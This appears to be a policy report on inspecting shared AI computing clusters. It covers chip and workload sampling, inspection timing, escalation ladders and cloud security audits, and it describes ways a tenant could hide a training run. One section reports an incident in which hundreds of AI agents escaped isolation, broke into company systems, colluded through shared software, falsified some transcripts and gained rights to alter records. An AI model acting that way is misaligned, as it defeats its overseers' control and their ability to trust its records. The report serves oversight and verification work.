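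The proposal depends on firmware that can recognise AI training, which is hard because climate models run on the same chips. Until somebody solves that problem, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would apply only to the rest. Exempting the pool of small users would leave 95% of the hypothetical cluster's chips under monitoring. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features. On time-shared chips, inspectors would also need the scheduler's log, since a saved piece of a model does not show which tenant was training it.

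### Sampling the workloads

Sampling works in a similar way for jobs. Suppose inspectors rerun a random fraction f of B's recorded computations and compare the results. If k of the records are false, the chance of selecting at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If inspectors re-execute one computation in a thousand (f = 0.001), a single false record has a 0.1% chance of being selected. The chance of selecting at least one false record is 9.5% if there are 100 of them, 63% if there are 1,000, 95% if there are about 3,000 and 99.995% if there are 10,000.

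How much B could train using 3,000 false records depends on how much computing each one covers. If each covers one short answer to a customer, B could hardly train anything. If each covers a day's work by 1,000 chips, together they cover 72 million chip-hours, about ten times what a training run of 10²⁵ operations requires. A rule therefore has to limit how much computing a single record may cover.

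Suppose the limit is one chip-hour. B's chips supply 18 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month, so at a rate of one in a thousand, inspectors would re-execute 18,000 of them. A hidden run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 7 million chip-hours, so inspectors would expect to select nearly 7,000 false records. Re-executing as few as eight random chip-hours a month would in theory give them a better than 95% chance of detecting such a run. The higher rate is useful mainly for detecting much smaller violations, and as a margin for checks that fail.

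The operator has to commit to the records before inspectors draw the sample, as in Cankaya's design, so that nobody can change the sampled records afterwards.

Re-execution covers only recorded work. If B runs a job without recording it, the job cannot be selected, whatever the value of f. Inspectors need compute accounting or network taps to check whether the records are complete. They should report both the share of chip-hours with a record and the share of records they sampled. If a tenth of a month's chip-hours have no record, a 99.9% detection rate for false records does not apply to the work done in those hours.

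### Combining methods

Suppose a particular violation has a 5% chance of escaping an inventory check, a 10% chance of escaping re-execution and a 20% chance of escaping a power meter. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of escaping all three. This is correct only if the methods fail independently, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely.

All three methods could rely on the operator's table of which servers belong to B. If the table is false, inspectors count the wrong chips, re-execute the wrong jobs and read the wrong meters. If a false table accounts for 4 percentage points of each method's failure rate, the chance that all three miss the violation is just over 4%, about forty times the product of their failure rates. Without evidence that the methods fail independently, inspectors can safely claim only that the combination is at least as good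 as the best single method, which here misses 5%.

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as "largely independent", but their account shows that some layers share weaknesses. Network taps and sensors may both depend on small trusted clusters to analyse what they record, so a design flaw in those clusters could affect both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both work poorly if a violation needs only a few loyal accomplices. Interviews and power meters are more independent of each other, because a loyal engineer's lies about a job would not reduce the electricity it uses.

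Checks within a single method can be partly independent of each other. In Cankaya's design, several groups of computers repeat a calculation using chips from different suppliers, so a hidden fault in one supplier's chips is unlikely to affect every group. But the groups can all reach the same wrong conclusion if they start from the same incomplete records.

### False alarms

More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose inspectors wrongly flag one chip in a thousand, perhaps because a label has worn away. With 300 checks, they have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm even if the cluster is in order. With 2,950 checks, the chance is 95%, and they should expect about three. If any mismatch counted as a violation, operators would be more likely to be penalised wrongly when inspectors checked more chips, so inspectors need to recheck any mismatch before they accuse anybody.

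False alarms matter most when few tenants cheat. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 projects, two of which secretly belong to a larger training effort. A test of project activity that flags 95% of guilty projects and 5% of innocent ones would flag about two guilty projects and 50 innocent ones. Fewer than 4% of the flagged projects would be guilty.

If inspectors ran a second test with the same error rates on the flagged projects, about 1.8 guilty and 2.5 innocent ones would remain on average. About 42% of the remaining suspects would be guilty, which may justify an interview but not a suspension. Requiring both tests to flag a project also lowers the chance of catching a guilty one from 95% to about 90%. If inspectors instead acted on an alarm from either test, they would catch 99.75% of guilty projects but flag about 97 innocent ones.

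These figures again assume that the two tests err independently. If both react to the same unusual but legal software, the second will flag the same innocent projects as the first. Reading the code or asking the project's lead researcher would be a better second step, because a misleading power reading should not affect the result of either.

### How much of the world's computing is known

Sampling one cluster at a time works poorly if several owners each lend a small part of their chips to the same forbidden run. Shavit proposes sampling all owners' chips together, as though one party owned them all, but this covers only the chips that inspectors know about. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, finding a run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days would take about 232,000 samples a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors,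 fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

Outsiders' knowledge of AI computing clusters has grown quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 machines and estimated that they represented 10–20% of the total. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites, which held some 15% of the H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered (about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million). By 16 September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing.

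The remaining 56% is not necessarily secret. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing at the end of 2025. A regulator with access to those five companies' asset registers could probably locate more chips than outside researchers can, although the registers would not identify the tenants.

The 86 sites are also not a random sample. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media and its own earlier research. These sources favour large, well-publicised projects, so the known 44% may be unrepresentative of the rest. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which makes it easier to cover a large share of the world's chips with few sites.

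### What satellites add

Outsiders can use satellite images to check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise a data centre by its large halls, substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment. Most of these features are visible at a resolution of 50 centimetres. A series of images can show when construction began and how far it has progressed. In case studies of a site in the United Arab Emirates and of Colossus in Memphis, the images did not always match the companies' public statements.

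The images do not show the chips. Analysts estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, then divide by the power each chip needs, based on the type its owner is likely to use. TechSpot reports Epoch AI's warning that the speed of the cooling fans alone can double or halve the estimate. For the hypothetical cluster, which needs about 140 megawatts, an estimate of twice the true power would add 100,000 nonexistent chips to the count. *Largest AI Data Center*, a summary of Epoch AI's data, notes that chip types and numbers have been disclosed for a few sites, including Colossus 1 and 2, which makes the estimates for those sites more reliable.

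Small sites are harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on data centres of at least 50–100 megawatts, since smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a site with 5,000 chips needs only 7 megawatts. A cheat could therefore split 100,000 chips among twenty such sites and, if distributed training works well enough, link them for a single training run.

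This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can follow the chips from a small number of starting points. Satellites remain useful for checking that declared sites exist and for spotting large undeclared ones. They can't tell tenants apart inside a building, so they add nothing to the other three kinds of coverage.

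### The missing 1.5% in Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in July 2026, gives a far higher estimate of coverage. It recommends a strategy called Plan A, in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and the governments could trace the others through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. The two countries would then move the chips to licensed sites that each side could inspect.

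In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) similarly report that about 99% of the relevant computing is in large data centres that governments could declare. The two figures aren't independent, because both come from the same group, and Astral Codex Ten's author wrote part of the plan.

The 98.5% is consistent with Epoch AI's 44%. Epoch AI measures what researchers have already found from public sources, while the AI Futures Project forecasts what two governments could find with access to sales records if they cooperated under a political agreement that does not currently exist.

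Smuggling may put some chips out of inspectors' reach. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a world total of about 20 million. The median is about 3% of that total, and the low end is close to 1.5%. A manufacturer's customer records would lead only to the first buyer, who may have lied about where the chips were going. The Chinese government could still declare many of these chips to inspectors if it wanted the agreement to work.

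Estimates of national totals are also too rough to reveal a gap of 1.5% of the world's stock, which is 300,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including those it rents abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. China could declare 300,000 too few, and its total would still look plausible to an outsider without sales records or inspections to check it against.

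The AI Futures Project accepts that a state might hide 1.5% of chips but argues that the agreement could survive this. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving themselves) and gain a decisive advantage. This assumes that computing power remains a main limit on progress, and better training methods would shorten the time needed.

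The hidden share matters much more under a rule with a fixed threshold. At the rate used above, 300,000 H100s would perform 10²⁵ operations in about a day and 10²⁶ in under ten days. Inspectors would have to keep the number of hidden chips below about 7,900, or 0.04% of the world's stock, to prevent those chips from completing a run of 10²⁶ operations within a year.

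## How often to inspect, and with how much notice

A check of 300 random chips has a 95% chance of revealing that somebody altered 1,000 of the cluster's chips before the inspectors arrived. It cannot detect alterations made the following week. A tenant that knows the date of the next visit can also plan around it. An inspectorate therefore has to decide how many visits to make, how to choose the dates and how far ahead to announce them.

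### Timetables, random dates and triggers

If inspectors visit the hypothetical cluster every 91 days and tenant B starts a 30-day violation without knowing the timetable, there is a 30 in 91 chance, or 33%, that a visit will fall during the violation. If B knows the timetable and starts the day after a visit, the chance is zero, as it would be for any violation shorter than 91 days. With four visits a year on random dates, the chance is 28%, whatever B knows about the method. Random visits are therefore slightly less likely to fall during an accidental violation, but much more likely to fall during one planned to avoid inspection.

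The date of the next visit also has to stay unpredictable after each inspection. If an inspectorate promised exactly one visit per quarter, on a random day, to spread its work evenly, and came on the tenth day, B would know that it wouldn't be inspected for the remaining 81 days. Visits that arrive at a constant random rate avoid this, because the chance of one tomorrow is the same whether the last was yesterday or a year ago.

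Inspectors can also wait for a trigger, such as an odd meter reading or a report from an employee. This focuses their time where something may be wrong, but if they rely on triggers alone, they never inspect a violator who sets off no alarm. Continuous monitoring covers the hours between visits, though its readings seldom show what a job was for. Combining monitoring with random visits improves the chance of detection. If instruments have an 80% chance of flagging a 30-day violation and four random visits have a 28% chance of coinciding with it, there is an 86% chance that the instruments flag it or a visit coincides with it, assuming the two methods fail independently.

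Ansari rates periodic and surprise visits to data centres as deployable now, but says they are labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. He also cites a four-level scale of audit assurance by Brundage and colleagues. Its highest level combines short-notice visits with hardware attestation, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for active deception. Brundage's team considered that level not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

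### When a violation does not pay

Game theorists treat inspection as a contest in which each side anticipates the other. In the simplest version, p is the probability that inspectors check B while there is something to find, and q is the probability that the check reveals it. B gains g if it escapes and loses c if inspectors catch it. Its expected return from cheating is:

(1 − pq)g − pqc

Cheating does not pay if this is zero or less, which gives the condition:

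pq ≥ g/(g + c)

To deter a tenant that expects to gain $100 million from a hidden training run and would lose $100 million if caught, inspectors need a 50% chance of catching it. If the loss is $900 million, 10% is enough. A tenant with little to lose is harder to deter. If a company with $500 million in assets hopes to gain $4.5 billion, no fine can take more than the $500 million, so inspectors need a 90% chance of catching it.

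Multiplying p by q has some formal support. *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (2025) proves, for a model of public spending, that inspections that are conclusive only part of the time affect incentives in the same way as proportionally fewer inspections that are always conclusive. The proof assumes that the chance of a conclusive result does not depend on what the inspected party has done. A tenant that hides its work breaks this assumption, so inspectors should use the q they would achieve against a skilled cheat, which may be far below their average.

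The simple condition also depends on a tenant losing its gain when inspectors catch it. B may not lose the gain from a trained model, because it can keep a copy. Cheating then pays g − pqc on average, and the condition becomes pq ≥ g/c. If the gain and the loss were $100 million each, inspectors would have to catch B every time. If the loss were smaller than the gain, no amount of inspection would deter B.

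*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to organisations that handle personal data. In its example, an auditor checks 8 of 20 controls each year and recognises a deficiency in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a particular deficient control is therefore 32% in one audit and 69% over three. The book concludes that the detection rate within an audit matters more than how often audits take place, since automated checks can raise the rate at almost no extra cost. The example's numbers alone do not show this, because perfect recognition would raise the three-year chance to 78%, while two audits a year would raise it to 90%. The example also assumes that the control stays deficient for three years, whereas a forbidden training run may be over before the next audit.

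Tenants also have to believe that the visits will continue. If everybody complies, inspectors may find nothing for years, and a government looking for savings may cut their budget. A guaranteed budget and proof that the dates are random would both help. At the start of the year, the inspectorate could give tenants a cryptographic commitment to its list of dates and reveal the list when the year ends. Tenants could then check that nobody had picked the dates to harass them, although the inspectorate would have to keep the list from leaking.

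### Visit rates and the length of a training run

If random visits come at an average rate r, the chance that none falls within a violation of length L is e^(−rL). The chance that at least one does is therefore:

1 − e^(−rL)

With four visits a year, the chance that at least one falls during a violation is 28% if the violation lasts 30 days and 63% if it lasts 90 days. The table applies the formula to training runs in the hypothetical cluster, again at 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, and assumes that the violation leaves no record once it ends.

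| Violation | Length | Chance of meeting it with four visits a year | Visits a year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations on tenant A's 60,000 chips | 4.8 days | 5% | about 174 |
| 10²⁵ operations on tenant B's 25,000 chips | 11.6 days | 12% | about 73 |
| Any 30-day violation | 30 days | 28% | about 28 |
| Any 90-day violation | 90 days | 63% | about 9 |
| 10²⁶ operations on tenant B's chips | 116 days | 72% | about 7 |

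Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips running for multiple months. A random visit each quarter would probably fall during a run of that length. But a larger or faster cluster finishes the same work sooner, so an interval that suits today's runs may be too long for the next generation of chips. A rule could instead base each tenant's visit rate on the shortest time in which it could complete a violation, which is the compute threshold divided by the number of operations its chips can perform in a day. A tenant that doubled its chips would then receive twice as many visits.

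The table's figures also hold only if inspectors recognise the violation whenever they encounter it. If they have an independent 50% chance of recognising it on each visit, they need 56 visits a year instead of 28 for a 90% chance of catching a 30-day violation. Deterrence can require far fewer visits. If B would lose its gain plus nine times that amount when caught, a 10% chance of detection is enough, which takes about three visits a year at the same 50% recognition rate.

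The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. That is roughly 2.3 per facility, far fewer than 28 visits a year. If these were random visits, they would coincide with a 30-day violation only 17% of the time. The IAEA can manage with so few because seals, cameras and accounts of nuclear material preserve evidence between visits.

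### Random checks or periodic reviews

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) examines which pattern of inspections keeps a firm making an effort at the lowest cost. In the model, the quality of the firm's product is either high or low and changes from time to time, with better odds of high quality if the firm makes an effort. Customers pay according to the firm's reputation. A regulator can pay for an inspection, which reveals the true quality to everyone.

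If the regulator mainly wants to motivate the firm, random inspection at a constant rate is best. With fixed dates, the firm would work hard just before a visit and relax just after. If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed dates are better, because a random visit may come soon after the last one, when there is little new to learn. Varas and colleagues give restaurant hygiene as an example of random inspection, since a restaurant could clean up for an announced visit. American aircraft, by contrast, have certain checks every 400–600 flight hours, because finding a fault in time can prevent a disaster.

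When both aims matter, the best policy exempts each firm from further inspection for a fixed period after a visit. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times.

In a shared cluster, a yearly review is reasonable for locks, fire protection and procedures for destroying old hardware, because these change slowly and an honest operator also wants to know about their faults. Random checks suit workloads better. A holiday from workload inspections after a good result would be a mistake, because thirty days without inspection would give B time for more than two runs of 10²⁵ operations. The holiday works in the model because quality tends to persist after a good inspection, but B can change what its chips are computing within minutes.

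The model leaves out fines, and Varas and colleagues expect that direct financial penalties would strengthen the case for inspecting on fixed dates. Their result therefore supports random visits most strongly where a regulator can publish its findings but has little power to punish.

### Records that outlast the violation

If the cluster keeps tamper-evident records, inspectors can discover a violation after it has ended. Suppose the records survive for R days afterwards. The period in which a visit can find the evidence grows from L to L + R, and the chance that at least one visit falls within it becomes:

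1 − e^(−r(L + R))

If records are kept for 180 days, four random visits a year give a 90% chance that at least one takes place while a 30-day violation is under way or still in the records. Without records, it takes 28 visits a year to reach the same chance. Records also remove much of the advantage of surprise. If inspectors come every 91 days and records are kept for longer than that, B gains little by starting a violation the day after a visit, because the evidence will still be there at the next one.

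This works only if the record exists and inspectors examine the right part of it. A job that nobody recorded stays hidden unless the missing chip-hours reveal it. There is also no maximum gap between random visits. With an average of four a year, the chance that more than a year will pass between one visit and the next is 1.8%. An inspectorate could cover this risk by adding one fixed records audit a year and requiring operators to keep the evidence for fifteen months.

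Keeping everything for that long is expensive. By the earlier traffic estimate, B's chips generate about 800 terabytes a day before compression, or 144 petabytes in 180 days. Fingerprints and invoices take up far less space, but inspectors can't re-execute a job from its fingerprint. As a compromise, inspectors could select a random thousandth of the recorded traffic each week, after the operator has committed to it. The operator would keep that sample, about 0.8 terabytes a day, for the full fifteen months and delete the rest after a few weeks. But if an employee reports a violation from the previous spring, most of the evidence will be gone.

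### Detecting a violation in time

Nuclear inspectors decide how often to check a material partly by how quickly someone could turn it into a weapon, so plutonium metal needs much more frequent checks than natural uranium. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a material's conversion time as the time needed to make it into metal parts for a nuclear explosive, not counting transport or final assembly. This is about 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds of these materials, one to three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched or natural uranium.

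The IAEA's inspection goal for a facility has a timeliness component and a quantity component. The timeliness component requires enough periodic checks to conclude that nobody has abruptly removed a "significant quantity", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, during the calendar year. The quantity component also covers small removals that add up over an accounting period. These goals are hard to meet even for an established agency. FDD (2017), an American think tank, reports that in 2000 the IAEA fully met its timeliness goals for weapons-usable material at 85% of the facilities concerned and partly met them at another 7%.

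Tenant B could also cheat quickly or slowly. It would need 11.6 days to perform 10²⁵ operations with all its chips, or about 231 days with 1,250 of them (5%). At least one of four random visits a year would have a 92% chance of falling within the slower run, but inspectors would have to notice activity on just 5% of the chips. Compute accounting over a whole quarter would probably be a better test.

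The comparison with conversion time is less encouraging, because B could send out a trillion-parameter model, about 2 terabytes, over a 10-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes. Once training ends, there may be almost no time left to keep the model inside the building. To prevent the model from spreading, inspectors have to detect the run before it finishes, which for B means within 11.6 days. Visits alone are unlikely to achieve that, so inspectors would need instruments that report daily.

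Late detection still has some value. A regulator can fine B, forbid it to sell the model and order it to delete its copies, though the regulator can't prove that no copies remain elsewhere. The prospect of a fine also deters, even if the fine comes six months later. The IAEA describes the risk of early detection as a deterrent, but adds that this matters in very few cases, if any, because states accept safeguards voluntarily to build confidence.

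### How much warning to give

Advance notice weakens some checks much more than others. B could stop a job, delete a saved model or change a switch setting within a few minutes. An operator could undo a physical change within a day. For example, ten technicians who each take an hour per server would need 12.5 hours to put genuine chips back into 125 altered servers. Notice weakens a log check much less if the inspectors already hold the log's fingerprint.

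An owner with several sites could also move chips between them. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing nuclear material from other facilities for the length of an inspection. Inspectors can make this harder by visiting several of the owner's sites on the same day or comparing serial numbers across sites.

Operators have good reasons to want some warning. Visitors need a safety briefing before they enter halls with high-voltage equipment and pressurised coolant. A tenant may want to send its own escort and cover its screens. Most of this can be arranged in advance, so that only the date of the visit is a surprise. Named inspectors could take the safety course once a year, each tenant could keep an escort on call, and the contracts could specify which rooms and records a visit may include.

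Inspectors who arrive at short notice can read logs, switch settings and meters while the jobs continue. If they also take 300 servers out of service for an hour each to examine a chip in every one, the tenants lose 2,400 chip-hours, worth about $28,000 at the price Google pays SpaceX. Twenty-eight such visits a year would cost the tenants about $780,000, slightly more than the roughly $700,000 cost of stopping all of A's chips for a single hour. But if a sampled server is working on a large training job, the whole job may stop until a spare takes over, so inspectors should let the operator prepare a replacement without telling it which server they will pick.

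An inspection could begin in stages. As soon as the inspectors announced themselves, the operator would stop all deletions and hand over fingerprints of its current logs and switch settings. Cameras or inspectors would watch the loading bays while the escorts gathered. An hour or two later, the team would look first at running jobs and network settings, which are easiest to change, and leave the racks until last. A resident inspector could begin sooner.

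### From anomaly to investigation

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a right, modelled on the chemical weapons treaty, to request challenge inspections of data centres suspected of exceeding computing limits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say such a right may go unused because a state may not want to accuse a country that has a powerful ally. They would therefore let certain anomalies in the monitoring data trigger an inspection automatically.

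Sending inspectors to check every alarm would be wasteful, because most alarms will have innocent causes. The classifier discussed earlier would wrongly flag about ten of B's groups of chips a day, or about 3,650 a year. If written questions and records resolved 99% of these cases, about 37 a year would need a visit. An escalation ladder sets out in advance how a case moves from a quick, inexpensive check to a more intrusive one. The time limits in the table are illustrative, and no regime has tested them.

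| Step | What starts it | What inspectors do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | An odd reading, a missing record, a reported incident or a specific claim by an employee | Order the parties to preserve evidence, ask for an explanation and re-execute selected jobs | 4 days |
| Short-notice visit | No answer, or one that conflicts with the records | Check chips, cables and running jobs, and interview staff separately | 3 days, including travel |
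| Full investigation | Evidence of a violation, serious harm or obstruction | Obtain complete data, question managers and test the models involved | First findings in 2 weeks |

If an alarm sounded on the first day of B's hidden run, the query and the visit would be over by the eighth day, more than three days before the run could reach 10²⁵ operations. Tenant A could finish a run of that size in less than five days, so a strong alarm about A should lead straight to a visit. A report that somebody is deleting evidence should also lead straight to a visit.

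The parties also need a rule for refusals. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, or that an agreement could make it a violation in itself. In a shared cluster, the inspectors would first have to establish who refused, since one tenant should not be punished when the operator locks a door or another tenant objects to the inspectors' route.

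A whistleblower can alert inspectors before they know whom to interview. Baker and colleagues envisage whistleblower programmes with a narrow scope and private reporting.

If inspectors visit the day after an employee talks to them, the timing can expose that employee as an informant. Frequent random visits reduce this risk. With 28 visits a year, the average gap is 13 days, so one more attracts little attention, whereas it would stand out if there were only four a year. Inspectors should also look at unrelated servers during the visit, so that their route does not reveal what the employee told them.

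Reports can be malicious or mistaken, and a rival's employee might use one to disrupt B. Asking for details that inspectors can check, such as a date, a job name or a rack number, protects B without requiring the informant to prove the whole case.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Between 29 July and 16 August 2026, three outside researchers made the site visits for a triggered review of an AI incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in its internal cybersecurity tests got round the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and broke into parts of the research systems of OpenAI itself and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike a cluster inspection, the review concerned the models' behaviour and took place at OpenAI's invitation, but it shows how much time, data and cooperation such an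 investigation needs.

Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 AI agents, each supposed to be working alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through software they shared. About 700 of them joined the attack. It lasted roughly three days, from 11 to 13 July, so four inspections a year on random dates would have had about a 3% chance of coinciding with it.

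The researchers and OpenAI agreed on terms on 29 July, 16 days after the period under review ended. They planned two days at OpenAI's offices, covering seven questions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the later break-in to its own systems. OpenAI twice invited the team back, and the work took six days over three visits. The researchers spoke to nine OpenAI staff in some depth. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the research model responsible for most of the activity.

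The extra visits gave the researchers much more complete evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' work, then another 200 or so. The researchers traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that had written them and found that most of those agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and found that the set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that the researchers could understand. The researchers estimated that the final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board. A team limited to its first two days would have had to draw its conclusions from transcripts that missed most of the attack.

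Some evidence was lost before Wijk and colleagues arrived. On 6 July, after an outage and a security investigation, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the shared software, which erased the earlier messages. By the time it collected the later messages on 20 July, agents had obtained administrator rights that could have let them alter the records. Wijk and colleagues thought significant tampering unlikely but could not rule it out. They also found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts. An order to preserve evidence at the first outage, with fingerprints of the records stored where the agents could not reach them, would have reduced these doubts.

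The transcripts were so long that the researchers left most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The agents made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and the researchers could not rule out that the agents had misled them. Inspectors of a large cluster would have a similar quantity of logs to read, so they should have access to a model from a different developer.

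OpenAI did not pay for the assessment, but it could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the assessment's general scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they noted otherwise, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting decisions. A commenter on the online forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. A regulator with a legal right of entry would not depend on being invited back, though companies might help it less willingly.

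The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants more access in future, with investigators able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. The article adds that narrower first inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. Investigators of tenant B could likewise report within two weeks whether a forbidden run took place, then spend months finding out who approved it and where copies of the model went.

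## Audits ordered by operators, tenants and customers

OpenAI invited the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident. Similarly, in most audits of cloud providers, the provider chooses an auditor, pays for the work and shows the result to customers, who would otherwise each send their own questions. AI developers also have themselves audited. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that developers already hold security certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but see little evidence that outside assurance covers how the companies are governed or whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

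### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria for a SOC 2 report, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, so SOC 2 reports can differ widely in scope. The operator describes its system and controls, and an accounting firm tests the controls and gives an opinion. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Operators normally show these reports only to current and prospective customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

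ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that a company has assessed its risks, chosen controls to address them and reviewed how well those controls work. The standard lists 93 possible controls, and a company may leave some out if it explains why. The certificate lasts three years, with smaller annual audits in between. Companies can show it to anyone, but it contains little beyond their name, the dates and a short description of the scope.

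FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving the cloud services that federal agencies use. In its established procedure, an independent assessor tests the provider against a fixed list of controls, more than 300 for a system of moderate sensitivity, and an agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The provider then reports on known weaknesses every month and is reassessed every year. Since 2025 the programme has also been developing a faster route, called 20x, that relies more on automated evidence.

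The table compares these audits with the five claims that an inspector of a shared cluster may have to check.

| Claim | What the three audits can support | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The operator keeps an inventory of its equipment | An independent count |
| Tenants' identity | Only authorised people can log in to an account | Who ultimately controls the customer |
| Workloads | Almost nothing | What the chips computed, and how much |
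| Isolation | The design of the boundaries, and tests of a sample | Every tenant's settings on every day |
| Safety and security duties | The operator's security duties | The tenants' duties, including tests of their models |

These audits focus most on isolation between tenants because customers care about it. FedRAMP's guidance on simulated attacks includes an attempt to get from one tenant's account into another's. The audits pay almost no attention to workloads, since a cloud customer normally wants the provider to know as little as possible about its work. The resulting certificates are therefore of little use for rules based on the amount of computing. Ansari found that the EU, Britain and the United States had all relied on developers' own figures instead.

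A clean report can also miss failures because auditors test only a sample of cases. Suppose 600 employees and contractors left the operator during the year, and the operator failed to cancel access for 12 of them. An auditor who checked 25 leavers at random would have about a 60% chance of missing all 12. The auditor would still have done the job properly, because a SOC 2 opinion gives reasonable assurance about the controls as a whole and doesn't certify each case.

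The operator's description of its system can also leave out other companies. At a site like Abilene, Oracle could treat the building's owner as a separate supplier and exclude the owner's guards and doors from Oracle's SOC 2 report. A tenant would then need a second report from the owner. The tenant would also have to read the list of controls that the operator expects tenants to run themselves, since the auditor's conclusion may depend on those controls.

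Another weakness is that audit reports go out of date. If a Type 2 report covers January to December, a customer who reads it the following November has no audited evidence for the more than ten months since. The operator can cover the gap with an unaudited letter stating that nothing important has changed. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, assurance about access controls and monitoring more slowly, and assurance about governance slowest of all. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, three could appear between annual audits, so an annual audit may be frequent enough for checking locks and the procedure for cancelling passwords, but not for checking how models behave.

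The Cloud Security Alliance sets a minimum of one independent assessment a year for cloud providers that host AI. Under its guidelines, auditors should check that the provider's senior managers oversee the independence of the assessment, but those managers have an interest in a good result.

### Contractual rights and pooled audits

A customer that doesn't want to rely on the provider's auditor can send its own if its contract allows this. DORA requires banks' and insurers' contracts for important services to allow it. The detailed rules that accompany DORA also let these customers use certificates and the provider's own audit reports, but for critical functions they may not rely on these alone indefinitely.

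A contractual right to audit applies only to the other party to the contract. A hospital that uses tenant B's model has a contract with B but not with the operator, so it can audit the operator only if B has obtained the right to bring in its customers' auditors.

The rules under DORA also allow pooled audits, in which several customers audit a provider together, because hundreds of customers could otherwise each send a team to ask the same questions about the same site. In the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which European financial institutions formed in 2017 on the initiative of Deutsche Börse, banks and insurers contribute their own auditors to a joint team. The group has audited Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, among others. Google Cloud's *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* describes the 2020 audit, when travel restrictions made site visits difficult.

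Members of a pooled audit share a plan, a team and the evidence about the provider's common controls, but each institution remains responsible for its own conclusions. Pooling mostly saves people's time. In a hypothetical case, thirty banks that each sent ten auditors for a week would use 300 auditor-weeks. A joint team of twenty that stayed for three weeks would use 60, and the provider's engineers would explain their systems only once. Each bank would still have to check its own settings.

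Tenants A, B and C could pool an audit of the hypothetical cluster's operator in the same way. All three would have a strong interest in knowing whether the operator can read their models or whether one tenant can reach another's storage. None would have much reason to pay for a check on whether its own workloads were as declared, so their audit would probably leave that out.

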